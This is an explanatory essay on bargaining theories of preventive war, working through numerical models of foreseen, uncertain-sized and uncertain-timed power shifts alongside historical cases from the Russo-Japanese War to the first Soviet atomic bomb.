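# Uncertainty about the size and timing of expected power shifts as a cause of war

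## Why an expected shift in power can lead to war

A preventive war is one that a state starts now to avoid facing a stronger rival later. Political scientists trace such wars to a power shift, which is a change over time in each side's chance of winning a war and therefore in what it can demand in peace. The rising state expects to gain from the shift, and the declining state expects to lose. A declining state can be the strongest country in the world and still growing, as long as its rival is growing faster.

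Much of the theory deals with power shifts that both sides foresee. Real governments usually have to guess how strong a rival will become, by when, and sometimes whether it is arming at all, and a wrong guess can start a war that better knowledge would have prevented. Artificial intelligence has given the problem a new form, because outsiders find a rival's progress hard to observe and nobody can say with confidence how much that progress will help in battle. Explanations of all these uncertain cases build on the simple case, in which both sides know exactly how power will shift.

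### Why costly war is a puzzle

Governments know before they start a war that it will be destructive. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) argued that this makes war hard for theory to explain. If both sides lose something by fighting, both would do better to agree beforehand on terms that reflect the likely result and avoid those losses.

In his example, two players bargain over 100 dollars. Either can go to war, which costs each of them 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of the whole sum. War is worth 30 dollars to each player (half of 100, less 20), so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than 30. These splits form the bargaining range. More generally, if a state wins with probability p, and war costs it a and its opponent b, that state's share can range from p − a to p + b. The width of the range equals the total cost of the war.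 The result holds if the stakes are divisible and neither side likes gambling for its own sake.

An explanation of a war has to show what kept the two sides from finding a deal that both preferred to fighting, or from trusting each other to keep it. Greed does not explain this, and neither does the lack of a world government to keep order. A coming power shift does not explain it by itself either, because the rising state has a strong incentive to buy off an attack while it is weak.

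Some stakes, such as a throne, look impossible to divide. Fearon allowed this as a third, weaker explanation for war, after the two he thought important (private information and commitment problems). Powell (2006) argued that it is not a separate explanation. Two states could draw lots for an indivisible prize, with the same odds as in a war, and avoid the losses of fighting. They don't because the loser of the draw could refuse to hand over the prize, which is a commitment problem.

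### What one side knows and the other does not

Private information is relevant information that only one side has, such as the quality of its troops or the losses it would accept. If each player in the 100-dollar example feels sure of winning, each expects war to be worth 80 dollars, and no split of the 100 dollars gives both of them 80.

Fearon considers this explanation incomplete, since two sides that both want to avoid a war could tell each other what they know. But each also wants good terms. A weak state gains by posing as a strong one, and a strong state may have to hide how it plans to win. Statements made without expense or risk therefore do little to convince the other side, and a state that wants to be believed has to do something expensive or risky, such as mobilising its army.

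In 1904, Japan could not easily convince Russia of its military strength. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan and refused one compromise after another over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's odds of winning at fifty-fifty, provided that it attacked at once. He had better intelligence than the Russians, and he knew how much a decade of reform had improved an army that had seen little fighting. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts about that army, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have ruined the plan.

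This account of war does not cover shared ignorance, which is uncertainty that neither side can resolve, such as what an unfinished technology will be worth in war. Fearon followed the economist John Harsanyi in holding that two fully rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, so shared ignorance gives them nothing to conceal or disagree about. If analysts in two capitals study the same evidence and still differ, he attributed the difference to the limits of human reasoning. He suspected that those limits might matter more in practice than military secrets do. Leaders who took seriously their own ignorance of a rival's strength would become less confident of victory when the rival refused to back down, but he knew of no clear case in which leaders had done so.

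### Promises that a stronger state would break

A commitment problem exists when both sides prefer a deal to war, but the deal fails because one side would later have reason to break it. This problem can lead to war even when the two sides know everything about each other.

Fearon's simplest case is a pair of gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer mutual peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to walk away. States are in this position when striking first brings a large advantage. If attacking instead of waiting to be attacked raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, then under any division of the stakes at least one side would rather launch a surprise attack. A war started because an attack seems imminent is called pre-emptive. Fearon doubted that a first-strike advantage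 often causes war on its own. European leaders held extreme views about this advantage in July 1914, but they had been living at peace with the same weapons for years.

Preventive war has a longer time horizon than pre-emptive war. Levy, a political scientist, distinguishes the two by what leaders want. Leaders who pre-empt do not want war but feel they have no choice, while leaders who choose preventive war want to fight soon because they expect a worse war later. Those seeking a preventive war may still prefer the other side to move first, as German leaders did in 1914 when they insisted on waiting for Russia to mobilise.

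In Fearon's account, a declining state may go to war even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack later, because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once the rival has grown stronger. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had kept Kuwait and then taken Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it could have used its power over the oil supply in every later dispute. Saddam Hussein could not have removed that fear by promising restraint, whatever he intended at the time.

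### A shift that both sides foresee

In a simple example, a rising state and a declining state divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. In each period, the declining state either attacks or makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and if the rising state refuses the offer, they fight. The winner of a war in period 1 takes the prizes for both periods. A war subtracts 0.1 from each state's total, and neither state discounts gains in period 2. The rising state would win a war with probability 0.2 in period 1 and p₂ in period 2, and both states know these probabilities.

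In period 2 the rising state can get p₂ − 0.1 by fighting, so the declining state offers it exactly that and keeps 1.1 − p₂. If the declining state fights in period 1, it has a 0.8 chance of winning both prizes and loses 0.1 from the fighting, for an expected payoff of 1.5. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole of the first prize and then 1.1 − p₂, or 2.1 − p₂ in total. Fighting is better for it when 1.5 exceeds 2.1 − p₂, or when p₂ is above 0.6.

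If p₂ is 0.9, the declining state gets at most 1.2 from peace and 1.5 from war, so it attacks. If p₂ is 0.3, the rising state could get 0.3 by fighting in period 1 but expects only 0.2 from peace in period 2, so the declining state has to give it 0.1 of the period 1 prize to keep it from fighting. The declining state then gets 0.9 in period 1 and 0.8 in period 2. Peace holds because this total of 1.7 is more than the 1.5 it would get from war.

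| Rising state's later chance of winning (p₂) | Rising state's share under peace, period 1 then period 2 | Declining state's total from peace | Declining state's total from war now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1, then 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | Peace |
| 0.5 | 0, then 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | Peace |
| 0.6 | 0, then 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Indifferent |
| 0.9 | 0, then 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | War |

The war at 0.9 is wasteful because a deal could leave both states better off. If the declining state got all of the first prize and 0.6 of the second, it would end with 1.6 instead of 1.5, and the rising state would end with 0.4 instead of the 0.3 it can expect from a war. The rising state would accept this deal in period 1. But in period 2 it could get 0.8 by fighting, so it would no longer settle for 0.4. The declining state can foresee this in period 1, so the war happens even though neither state has lied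 or miscalculated.

The problem arises partly because the rising state has so little to give while it is weak. If it could borrow 0.4 against its future and pay that to the other state in period 1, the same division would result and neither side would need to trust the other. More generally, Powell argues in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that credit or foreign aid eases the problem. The rising state could also give away some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European custom of "compensation" this way, since a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

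Higher war costs also make an attack less likely. If war cost each side 0.2, the declining state would attack only if p₂ were above 0.8. If it cost each side 0.3, no shift in power would be large enough to make the declining state attack.

### How large a shift it takes

Powell found the condition that leads to fighting in this example and many others, including models of coups and civil wars. The bargaining surplus is everything there is to divide minus what each side could secure by fighting, which is the amount saved by avoiding war. War follows when the amount the rising state could secure by fighting grows from one period to the next by more than this surplus.

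In the example, the two prizes are worth 2 in total. Fighting at the outset would give the declining state 1.5 and the rising state 0.3, so the surplus from avoiding war is 0.2. The rising state's payoff from fighting then goes from 0.3 to p₂ − 0.1, an increase that exceeds the surplus exactly when p₂ is above 0.6.

Past the threshold in Powell's condition, no change in the bargaining procedure can prevent war. Below it, whether war occurs can depend on who makes the offers. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes the demands, so it keeps everything that avoiding war saves in period 2. Under that rule, the declining state in the example would attack at any p₂ above 0.4.

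This condition is hard to meet. Powell works through a version with infinitely many periods, in which war destroys part of the value of everything at stake. If war destroys a fifth of that value and the states are patient, the rising state's chance of winning has to jump by more than 25 percentage points from one period to the next. In his later survey, Powell calls shifts of that size open to suspicion, because a state that sees one coming can move money from consumption to arms and offset part of the shift.

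Krainin (2015) showed that slow shifts can also lead to war if they last long enough. By Powell's arithmetic, a declining state that waits ten periods can collect at most ten whole prizes, and after that only what the rising state cannot take by force. To states that care nearly as much about the distant future as about the present, ten prizes are a small part of the total, so the size of the whole shift matters, however gradual it is. Four percentage points a period add up to 40 after ten periods, well above the 25 in Powell's version. Krainin also found that the war may come only after a delay, so years of quiet during a rival's rise are weak evidence that the danger has passed. Both findings bring the bargaining models closer to power transition theory, an older school that attributes great wars to long-term changes in national strength.

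*The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) raises a harder objection. If a commitment problem causes a war, the fighting should remove it, or the two sides would have no reason to stop. The example avoids this problem by letting the winner take everything, but of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 ended short of total military victory for one side. In the paper's model, where war is a series of battles with bargaining in between, a large and rapid shift in power is not enough to cause war. Peace can survive if each side can credibly threaten to fight long enough to make a surprise attack unprofitable.

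This weakens the condition more as a predictor of war than as an explanation of leaders' motives. Fearon similarly does not think that German leaders' fear of growing Russian power caused the war in 1914 by itself. In his reading, the fear made them readier to risk a war, but at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped that Russia would give way.

### Where power shifts come from

In the example, the change to p₂ is exogenous, meaning that it happens whatever the two states decide, as when one economy grows faster than another for reasons outside either government's control. An endogenous shift results from a decision to invest in arms or technology. Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, illustrates the difference with Japan and West Germany in the 1980s. Both economies were gaining on that of the United States, but neither country turned its wealth into a large military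 or a nuclear arsenal, and the United States never treated them as threats. Iran was not gaining economically, yet a decision to build nuclear weapons would have transformed its position. Kocher is summarising work by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that shifts large and fast enough to threaten war are nearly always endogenous. A rival that can see such a decision being made can try to deter it.

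A concession can also shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, and war followed. The Finns refused largely because they believed he would use the gain to press for more. In the models, this danger depends on a concession causing a large, sudden shift in the military balance. If each small concession changes the balance only a little, the stronger side can make its gains gradually without a fight, but ceding a mountain pass or a river line may change the balance all at once.

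Whatever the source of the shift, the declining state acts on a forecast. This makes the theory hard to test, because researchers need to know what leaders expected, and the usual data record only how power actually shifted. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* tries to address this problem with a statistical model. The forecast can also be wrong. A declining state that expects p₂ to be 0.9 attacks and gets 1.5, but if the true figure was 0.3, it could have had 1.7 by staying at peace. A mistaken preventive war like this is fought against a state that was not arming, or whose rise would have been too small or too slow to justify the attack.

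Fearon left the combination of preventive fears and private information for later research, and Powell set uncertainty aside to keep his models tractable. But a real government has to decide without knowing how large the shift will be, how soon it will come, or whether its rival is arming at all.

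## When the size of the coming shift is unknown

Both sides often know that a state is rising and roughly when its new strength will arrive, but not how strong it will become. One change to the two-period example adds this uncertainty. Whether it leads to war depends on which state is uncertain.

### The example with two possible shifts

The numbers in this example are illustrative and chosen for easy arithmetic. As before, the rising state would win a war in period 1 with probability 0.2, fighting costs each side 0.1, and the declining state makes the offers. The rising state's chance of winning in period 2, p₂, is now 0.9 with probability q and 0.3 otherwise. Both states know q, and both see the true value of p₂ before they bargain in period 2. A rising state is a fast riser if its p₂ will be 0.9 and a slow riser if it will be 0.3.

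Attacking in period 1 still gives the declining state 1.5. If it keeps the peace, it will have to concede 0.8 of the second prize to a fast riser or 0.2 to a slow one.

Suppose neither state knows p₂. The rising state expects to get 0.2 + 0.6q in period 2. Fighting now is worth 0.3 to it, so if q is above 1/6, it won't fight even if the declining state keeps the whole first prize. The declining state then expects a total of 1.8 − 0.6q from peace. It attacks when q is above 1/2, which puts the average value of p₂ above 0.6, the threshold for a known shift. States that care only about expected totals treat an uncertain shift the same way as a certain shift of the average size.

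If both states know p₂, the declining state attacks a fast riser and makes a deal with a slow one, so the chance of war is q.

The remaining case is private information, where the rising state knows p₂ and its rival does not. The declining state must still give a slow riser 0.1 now to prevent a war. A fast riser expects 0.8 later, so it would keep the peace even if it got nothing now, but it will also accept the 0.1. The declining state can't tell which one it faces. If it gives up 0.1, its expected total is 1.7 − 0.6q, and it prefers to attack when q is above 1/3.

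The declining state could try to save the money by offering nothing. The fast riser would accept and the slow riser would fight, so the declining state would end up at war with the rival it had less reason to fear. Its expected total would be 1.5 − 0.3q, which is worse than attacking straight away.

| Probability of the large shift (q) | Chance of war if neither state knows p₂ | Chance of war if both know p₂ | Chance of war if only the rising state knows p₂ |
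|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 60% | 100% |

More knowledge can therefore cause a war or prevent one. At q = 0.4, two states that don't know p₂ stay at peace. If only the rising state learns p₂, war becomes certain. If its rival then learns p₂ too, the chance of war drops to 40%.

The gap between the thresholds of 1/3 and 1/2 comes entirely from the payment of 0.1. If a slow riser's later chance of winning were 0.4 instead of 0.3, it would expect 0.3 in period 2, which is as much as it could get by fighting now, so it would not need a payment. The declining state would then attack at any q above 0.4, whether or not its rival knew p₂. In this example, private information is more dangerous than shared ignorance because a state that knows it will stay weak has little reason to wait.

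### Attacking a weak rival and sparing a strong one

A declining state that doesn't know p₂ can err by attacking a slow riser, which is a mistaken preventive war, or by sparing a fast one.

When only the rising state knows p₂, the declining state gets 1.5 from attacking a slow riser, when peace would have given it 1.7. It gets 1.1 from sparing a fast riser, when attacking would have given it 1.5. The second mistake loses it twice as much as the first, so it can attack even when it thinks its rival is probably slow. At q = 0.4 it always attacks, and six times out of ten the rival would have stayed weak. When neither state knows p₂, there is no payment to make at these values of q, and either mistake loses the declining state 0.3. It then attacks only if its rival is more likely to be fast than slow.

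Not attacking a state that rises fast hurts the declining state but, unlike a war, destroys nothing. The declining state can even do better when neither state knows p₂: at q = 0.2, its expected payoff is 1.68, compared with 1.66 when both know, because knowing p₂ would lead to wasteful wars.

There is some evidence that this uncertainty keeps the peace. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that estimate future shifts from their own and their rivals' past and present capabilities and keep revising the estimates. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than in models where states know the coming shifts, and tests on power shifts and wars between states support the result. The statistical model in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* had found that a state is more likely to be attacked when its expected future chance of winning rises. Dong's dissertation,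 *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict*, adds a measure of how uncertain the expected shift is, and finds that large shifts provoke war less when they are more uncertain.

These findings fit the upper rows of the table better than the bottom one. At q = 0.6, shared ignorance raises the chance of war from 60% to 100%, because the average shift is large enough to fight over. Shared ignorance reduces the chance of war when the dangerous shift is one of the less likely outcomes. That may usually be the case, since very large shifts are rare, but not with a rival that most observers expect to pull far ahead.

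### Why a rising state gains by looking slow

In this example, a fast-rising state is tempted to hide how strong it will become, though the usual temptation in bargaining is to pose as strong. A fast riser that passes for a slow one gets 0.1 now and 0.8 later. If the declining state finds out, it attacks, and the fast riser can expect only 0.3. A slow riser gains nothing by looking fast, since that would only provoke an attack.

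Both kinds of rising state would therefore say that they don't expect to grow much, so the declining state learns nothing from it. Kocher makes this point about Iran, which would insist that its nuclear programme is peaceful whether or not it was. Haggling doesn't help much either. If the declining state could make a better offer after a refusal, a fast riser would also refuse the first offer, to look like a state with no future gains to wait for.

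Modest demands are therefore ambiguous. An E-International Relations essay describes Deng Xiaoping's maxim of "keeping a low profile", which put internal stability and economic development first while China bided its time. A state that expected to become very strong might do this to avoid alarming others, but so might a poor country that mainly wanted to get richer. Scholars have usually discussed the problem in terms of intentions. Yoder, in *The Uncertainty of Decline*, reports the conventional view that rising states hide hostile aims while they are still weak, so their cooperation proves little. In the example, a rising state has to hide its growth even if its only hostile aim is to drive a harder bargain later.

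Dong (2023), in *The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiation*, studies a similar situation in which the rising state needs time. One state knows whether it is rising or static, but its opponent will find out only in the second stage. Talks may stall because the state is playing for time, or for innocent reasons such as illness, slow couriers or trouble at home. The opponent sees the delay but not its cause, and must choose whether to fight or wait.

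In Dong's illustration, static states suffer innocent delays 45% of the time, whereas rising states always stall, so a delay makes the opponent more suspicious. If it initially saw a 20% chance that it faced a rising state, it will put the chance at about 36% after seeing a delay. If a rise would take the state's payoff from war from 0.35 to 0.9, the opponent fights once it thinks that chance is above about 36%.

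If the opponent's initial suspicion is below 20%, the rising state can stall, blame the post for the delay, and complete its rise in peace. If it is between 20% and 36%, a delay leads to war. Both results depend on the opponent not knowing what caused the delay. If the opponent could see who was responsible, rising states would not dare to stall, and peace would hold up to 36%. So concealment helps a rising state when its rival suspects little, but causes wars when the rival is moderately suspicious.

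Dong illustrates successful stalling with the twenty-one demands Japan presented to China in 1915, which would have given Japan control over much of the Chinese government. The foreign minister, Lu Tseng-Tsiang, pleaded ill health and the need to consult his president, and had his staff serve the Japanese diplomats tea and cigarettes through three-hour meetings. Meanwhile, China leaked the demands to Britain and the United States. Japan thought the European powers were too busy with the world war to interfere, so it had little reason to suspect that China's position would improve. By May, Japan had to drop the harshest demands.

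Russia had tried something similar in 1903, blaming illness in the royal family and the emperor's holidays for its slow replies over Manchuria. After months of this, Japan decided that Russia was using the time to build up its forces in the region, and attacked in 1904. Fearon uses the same war to show how Japan's hidden strength misled Russia. The two accounts may both be right, but then we can't tell from this case how much either secret contributed to the war. The Chinese case also fits the theory imperfectly, because China gained foreign backing rather than an army that could beat Japan.

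### Secrets that are worth more in battle

States also hide their strength to surprise an enemy. In the autumn of 1950, the US government had to decide whether its forces should advance through North Korea. It saw few signs that China was preparing to fight and concluded that China probably wouldn't. By late November, American commanders thought that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" were in the country. There were more than 300,000, who had marched over mountain roads under orders to stay still if an aircraft appeared. If China wanted to stop the American advance, it might have done so by showing this army.

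Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, uses a model to explain why a strong state might hide its strength. One state knows whether it is strong or weak and makes a demand. The other state doesn't know, and can either accept the demand or refuse and fight. Before fighting, it can mobilise extra forces, which is worth the expense only against a strong opponent. A weak state demands little. A strong state sometimes demands a lot, which reveals its strength, and sometimes makes the same small demand as a weak state. The small demand gets it worse terms if the other state accepts, but an unprepared enemy if the other state refuses.

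The strong state feigns weakness, by making the small demand, just often enough to leave its opponent on the verge of mobilising. If the opponent starts out thinking strength and weakness equally likely, and would mobilise if it thought the chance of strength was above 30%, the strong state makes the small demand about 43% of the time. When surprise is more valuable, the strong state feigns weakness less often, because an opponent with more to lose from being caught unprepared will mobilise on weaker evidence.

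Slantchev's strong state is already strong, and hiding its strength helps it only if there is a war, whereas a state that expects to rise fast hides its prospects to prevent one. Outsiders may find the two hard to tell apart, because both ask for little and hide their preparations.

The side with the secret could prove what it has, as soldiers have sometimes done. At Munfordville, Kentucky, in 1862, a Confederate general let the Union commander ride along his lines and count the guns, and the commander surrendered. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, points out that free and credible proof would remove the risk of war from Slantchev's model, since the strong state would use it. But Lindsey also builds a model in which proof is free and states still choose to fight.

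In Lindsey's model, a state has private information about how well an alternative plan of attack would work. Revealing it would get the state a peaceful deal based on its true strength, but would also tell its enemy which plan to prepare for. If the losses from war are small enough, and the enemy thinks a strong alternative plan is unlikely, the state does better by keeping the secret and fighting.

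Lindsey's main case is the Gulf War of 1991. American planners expected about 10,000 casualties from a direct assault on Kuwait, and Iraq believed losses on that scale would make the United States settle. An attack through the desert to the west would cause 3,000 to 5,000 American casualties. The United States could have proved that such an attack was possible, because the satellite navigation receivers its troops used were on sale to the public and Iraq could have driven across the desert to check. But Iraq would then have moved its defences, so the Americans kept quiet.

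A state can also benefit from looking stronger than it is. In 1756 the British overestimated the danger of a French invasion across the Channel and kept too many ships at home, which gave France the chance to take Minorca. Similarly, a state whose power is growing slowly, and which expects to be attacked anyway, might want its enemy to waste money on defences against weapons the rising state will never have.

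This matters for the example because slow risers could otherwise solve part of the problem by proving that they were slow. They would do so if they got even a small share of what peace saves, and a rival could then infer that any state that stayed silent was a fast riser. Both states would know p₂. But a state that proves its military programme is modest may also reveal where its forces are and how to beat them. A slow riser might therefore stay silent for the reason Lindsey gives, and its rival could not infer from its silence that it was growing fast.

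### How much depends on the assumptions

The example gives exact thresholds only because it leaves a lot out. It assumes, for example, that the declining state cares only about its average result. War is much riskier here, since it yields a total of either 1.9 or −0.1, while peace under shared ignorance yields 1.8 or 1.2 when q is above 1/6.

Even moderate caution can therefore prevent the war. Suppose the declining state adds 0.1 to each outcome, so that the worst counts as zero, and values the result by its square root. It then slightly prefers peace (1.14 against 1.13) even if both sides know that p₂ will be 0.9. A state that likes gambling, and values outcomes by their square instead, would attack under shared ignorance at any q above about 0.21. Caution would have a different effect if a strong rival might destroy the declining state, because peace could then be the bigger gamble.

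The rules of bargaining also matter, though they can't remove the problem. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, proved results that hold for any procedure in which either side can reject a settlement and fight. Some procedures always lead to peace if states are unsure only about each other's costs of fighting, but every procedure leaves some chance of war if they are unsure about each other's strength and those costs are low. The results differ because a state's strength affects both sides' payoffs from war, while its costs affect only its own.

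The same is true of future strength, although Fey and Ramsay's theorem concerns secrets about the present. In the example, when only the rising state knows p₂, no procedure can guarantee peace if q is above 0.4. A fast riser can insist on 0.8, which it could get by fighting in period 2, and a slow riser can insist on 0.3, which it could get by fighting at once. This leaves the declining state with less, on average, than the 1.5 it gets from attacking.

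It is more optimistic to assume that both states learn p₂ before the second round of bargaining. If only the rising state ever learns it, the declining state must make its period 2 offer without knowing how strong its rival has become. As long as q is below 3/4, it will risk an offer that only a slow riser accepts, and a fast riser will fight. This makes waiting less attractive, so the declining state attacks in period 1 whenever q is above 1/4, compared with 1/3 when both states learn p₂. Below 1/4 it waits, but war breaks out with probability q in period 2, when its rival is much stronger. At q = 0.2, the chance of war is therefore 20% instead of zero. If neither state ever learns p₂, the outcome is the same as when both do, because they can keep bargaining on the basis of its average value.

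Finally, leaders would need to know q rather precisely. Two advisers who put it at 0.3 and 0.4 agree that the rival will probably stay weak, yet when information is private, one should recommend peace and the other war. Past growth in armies and economies gives some basis for an estimate. There may be no such record for a new technology, and leaders may then either prepare for the worst or ignore the possibility.

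Two recent papers consider how uncertainty about artificial intelligence could affect a rival's decision to start a preventive war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as science fiction, which may make preventive war less likely. Clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself would make war more likely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that American promises of restraint are most likely to prevent such a war while rivals are still unsure how far ahead the United States will get and what it would do with its lead.

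## When the date of the shift is unknown

In the examples so far, the rising state's strength changes on a known date, between period 1 and period 2. With a new weapon, both sides often have a fair idea of how it would change the balance of power, but neither knows when the engineers will get it to work. Each year, the declining state has to decide whether to attack or wait another year.

Models of this problem use an arrival rate, the chance in each period that a new capability arrives if it has not already. At an arrival rate of 5% a year, the average wait is 20 years, but there is a 23% chance that the capability arrives within five years.

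### The value of waiting

As an illustration, suppose a state would lose 12 by striking a rival's weapons programme, and the strike would end the danger for good. If the rival gets the weapon first, the state can no longer strike and loses 1 a year for ever. The state's discount factor is 0.95, so a loss next year counts 95% as much as the same loss today. Losing 1 a year for ever, starting now, is therefore equivalent to losing 20 today.

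The arrival rate is λ, and the expected loss from never striking is L. By next year, either the weapon has arrived and the state faces a loss of 20, or it hasn't and the state again faces an expected loss of L. So L = 0.95 × [20λ + (1 − λ)L], which gives L = 19λ ÷ (0.05 + 0.95λ).

At an arrival rate of 5% a year, L is about 9.7, less than the 12 the state would lose by striking, so the state waits. At 20%, L is about 15.8, so the state strikes. The weapon would do the same harm in both cases, and only its expected arrival date differs.

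Putting off a strike for a year saves the state 0.6, which is 5% of the 12 it would lose by striking. But if the weapon arrives during that year, the state loses 20 instead of 12, and the extra 8 counts as 7.6 today. Waiting is therefore better when the chance of the weapon arriving that year is below 0.6 ÷ 7.6, or about 7.9%. This means that a state that would certainly strike on the eve of its rival's success may still have good reason to wait for years beforehand.

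All this assumes that one strike ends the danger. If the strike only stopped the programme for ten years and the 20% risk then returned, the state should accept a loss of no more than about 6.4 to carry it out.

### Who has the weapon, and who might get it

In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) use a bargaining model to study the choice between attacking and waiting. Two states, A and B, divide a stream of benefits, and in any period either can start a war that gives the winner the whole stream. After each peaceful period, chance determines whether either state acquires a new military technology. A's chance of winning a war can therefore take four values: p₀₀ when neither state has the technology, p₁₀ when only A has it, p₀₁ when only B has it, and p₁₁ when both do. The values p₀₀ and p₁₁ can differ. For example, having the stronger army may help A less once both states have nuclear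 weapons.

Each state has its own arrival rate. A state's rate may go up once its rival has the technology, because the state without it then knows it can be built and has someone to steal it from.

When both states have the technology, no further shift is coming and they stay at peace. When only A has it, A attacks if

λ × δ/(1 − δ) × (p₁₀ − p₁₁ − a − b) > 1 − (p₁₀ − a)

Here λ is B's arrival rate, δ is the discount factor, and a and b are A's and B's losses from war in each period. The left-hand side is the risk that A loses its monopoly, multiplied by the amount A would then lose in all later periods, net of the losses from war that peace avoids. The right-hand side is what A gives up this period by fighting, since B could avoid a war by letting A have everything, which is worth 1, while war is worth only p₁₀ − a to A.

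Suppose that the discount factor δ is 0.95, that war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 a year, and that B's success would cut A's chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.5. A then attacks if B's chance of succeeding each year is above about 5.3%. If war reduced each side's payoff by 0.2 a year, A would not attack even if B were certain to succeed next year.

War is therefore more likely when the shift is large, probable and lasting. A adds up its losses over all later periods, so it has less reason to fight if a newer technology will soon change the balance again.

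In Fearon's and Powell's models the shift is certain, so wars come just before actual shifts in power. In this model, states act on the shifts they expect. A state may start a war over a weapon that its rival would not have built for decades, or do nothing in the year before the rival builds one. Wars should therefore be only weakly correlated with actual shifts in power.

War can also break out before either state has the technology. State A may attack if the average of the balances that might follow is much worse for it than today's balance. It must also consider that whichever state gets the technology first might start a war to keep its monopoly. In the earlier models, the state that gained from the shift never had a reason to attack, so its rival had only a bad peace to fear. Here a state may also face a later war, which makes attacking early more attractive.

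This result holds only if both states know which technology is coming. Most new technologies change the military balance only a little, so states that don't know which one is coming should expect a modest shift and stay at peace. Bas and Coe therefore expect wars of this kind mainly when a powerful technology is already known and is spreading to new places, as firearms and later nuclear weapons did.

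### The Musket Wars and the war of 1967

In the early nineteenth century, European traders and whalers began to visit the northern coast of New Zealand, and the Maori tribes there bought muskets from them. These tribes raided the tribes to the south, which had no muskets. The fighting went on for almost thirty years, and by some estimates the islands lost more than a quarter of their Maori population to it. Earlier wars between tribes had usually been short and local, with few deaths.

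In Bas and Coe's interpretation, the northern tribes fought because their advantage was temporary. European ships would soon trade elsewhere, and nobody could predict where they would land or could stop the nearest tribe from buying guns. Muskets also made attacks less risky, since attackers could keep their distance, and the potato, another import, could feed a war party on a long march.

The timing fits Bas and Coe's account, but they infer the motive from the circumstances, not from anything Maori leaders said. Easy victories would also have tempted a tribe that expected to keep its monopoly forever. According to the model, such a tribe could have demanded land or tribute without fighting, but that assumes its neighbours would have given in.

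The war of June 1967 is their example of a conflict that began before either side had a usable nuclear weapon. Israel and Egypt both had nuclear programmes, but Israel's was far ahead, which gave Egypt reason to attack early. Some historians argue that Israel interpreted Egyptian troop movements into Sinai as preparation for a preventive attack on Israel's nuclear programme, and struck pre-emptively.

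Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, reports that Egypt had plans during the crisis to destroy Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site. But armies plan for many things, and other historians dispute that the nuclear programme had much to do with the war. Bas and Coe don't try to settle the matter, but they point out that once Israel had the bomb, it never seriously considered attacking Egypt to preserve its advantage. Egypt's chances of building a bomb were poor after its defeat, and it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty a year later.

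### What a quiet year means

A real government would not know whether the arrival rate was 5% or 20%. It could learn something from each year without a weapon, but what it should infer depends on how the programme works.

Suppose that the rate is constant and equally likely to be 5% a year (a slow programme) or 20% (a fast one). The expected loss from never striking is then 12.8, so the state in the illustration would strike at once. Now suppose that something prevents it from striking for four years and no weapon appears in that time. A fast programme has a 41% chance of producing nothing in four years, while a slow one has an 81% chance. The state's estimate of the chance that it faces a fast programme therefore falls from 50% to 33%, and its expected loss from never striking falls to 11.8. It no longer wants to strike, and each further year without a weapon makes it less inclined to do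 so.

Most weapons programmes have to get through several stages, so the longer a programme goes without producing a weapon, the more likely it is to produce one in the next year. Suppose a programme has two stages, outsiders can't see which one it is in, and it has a 15% chance each year of finishing its current stage. If it finishes the first, it immediately gets a try at the second. As years pass without a weapon, it becomes more likely that the programme has finished the first stage and needs only one more success.

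| Quiet years so far | Chance that the programme is in its second stage | Chance of a weapon in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 23% | 5.2% |
| 4 | 38% | 7.0% |
| 6 | 47% | 8.3% |

The state strikes once the chance of a weapon in the next year exceeds 7.9%, which happens after the sixth quiet year. There is a 28% chance that the weapon arrives before then. If it doesn't, there is a 53% chance that the strike hits a programme still in its first stage, which the state would have left alone had it known.

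Two analysts could agree that a rival has produced nothing for six years and still draw opposite conclusions about its prospects, if one thinks the task may be beyond the rival and the other thinks the rival is making steady progress.

### The Soviet bomb

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build them. In June 1946 President Truman wrote a note to himself that mentioned dropping a bomb on Stalin. Senior officials seriously considered a preventive attack, but the United States never launched one.

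American intelligence agencies thought the first Soviet nuclear test would most likely come by 1953, with a small chance of one in 1951 or 1952. Some influential analysts expected it much later. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. According to the historians Bas and Coe cite, the agencies had very little information about the Soviet programme and did not know how thoroughly Soviet spies had penetrated the American one. Some analysts also believed, wrongly, that the United States had cornered the market for the nuclear material needed to build a bomb.

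Bas and Coe treat this as a case in which the arrival rate started low and was expected to rise. If American leaders thought they had until 1951 at the earliest, they could put off a war and the expense of preparing for one. The Soviet Union then got lucky and finished its bomb before the risk looked high enough to act on.

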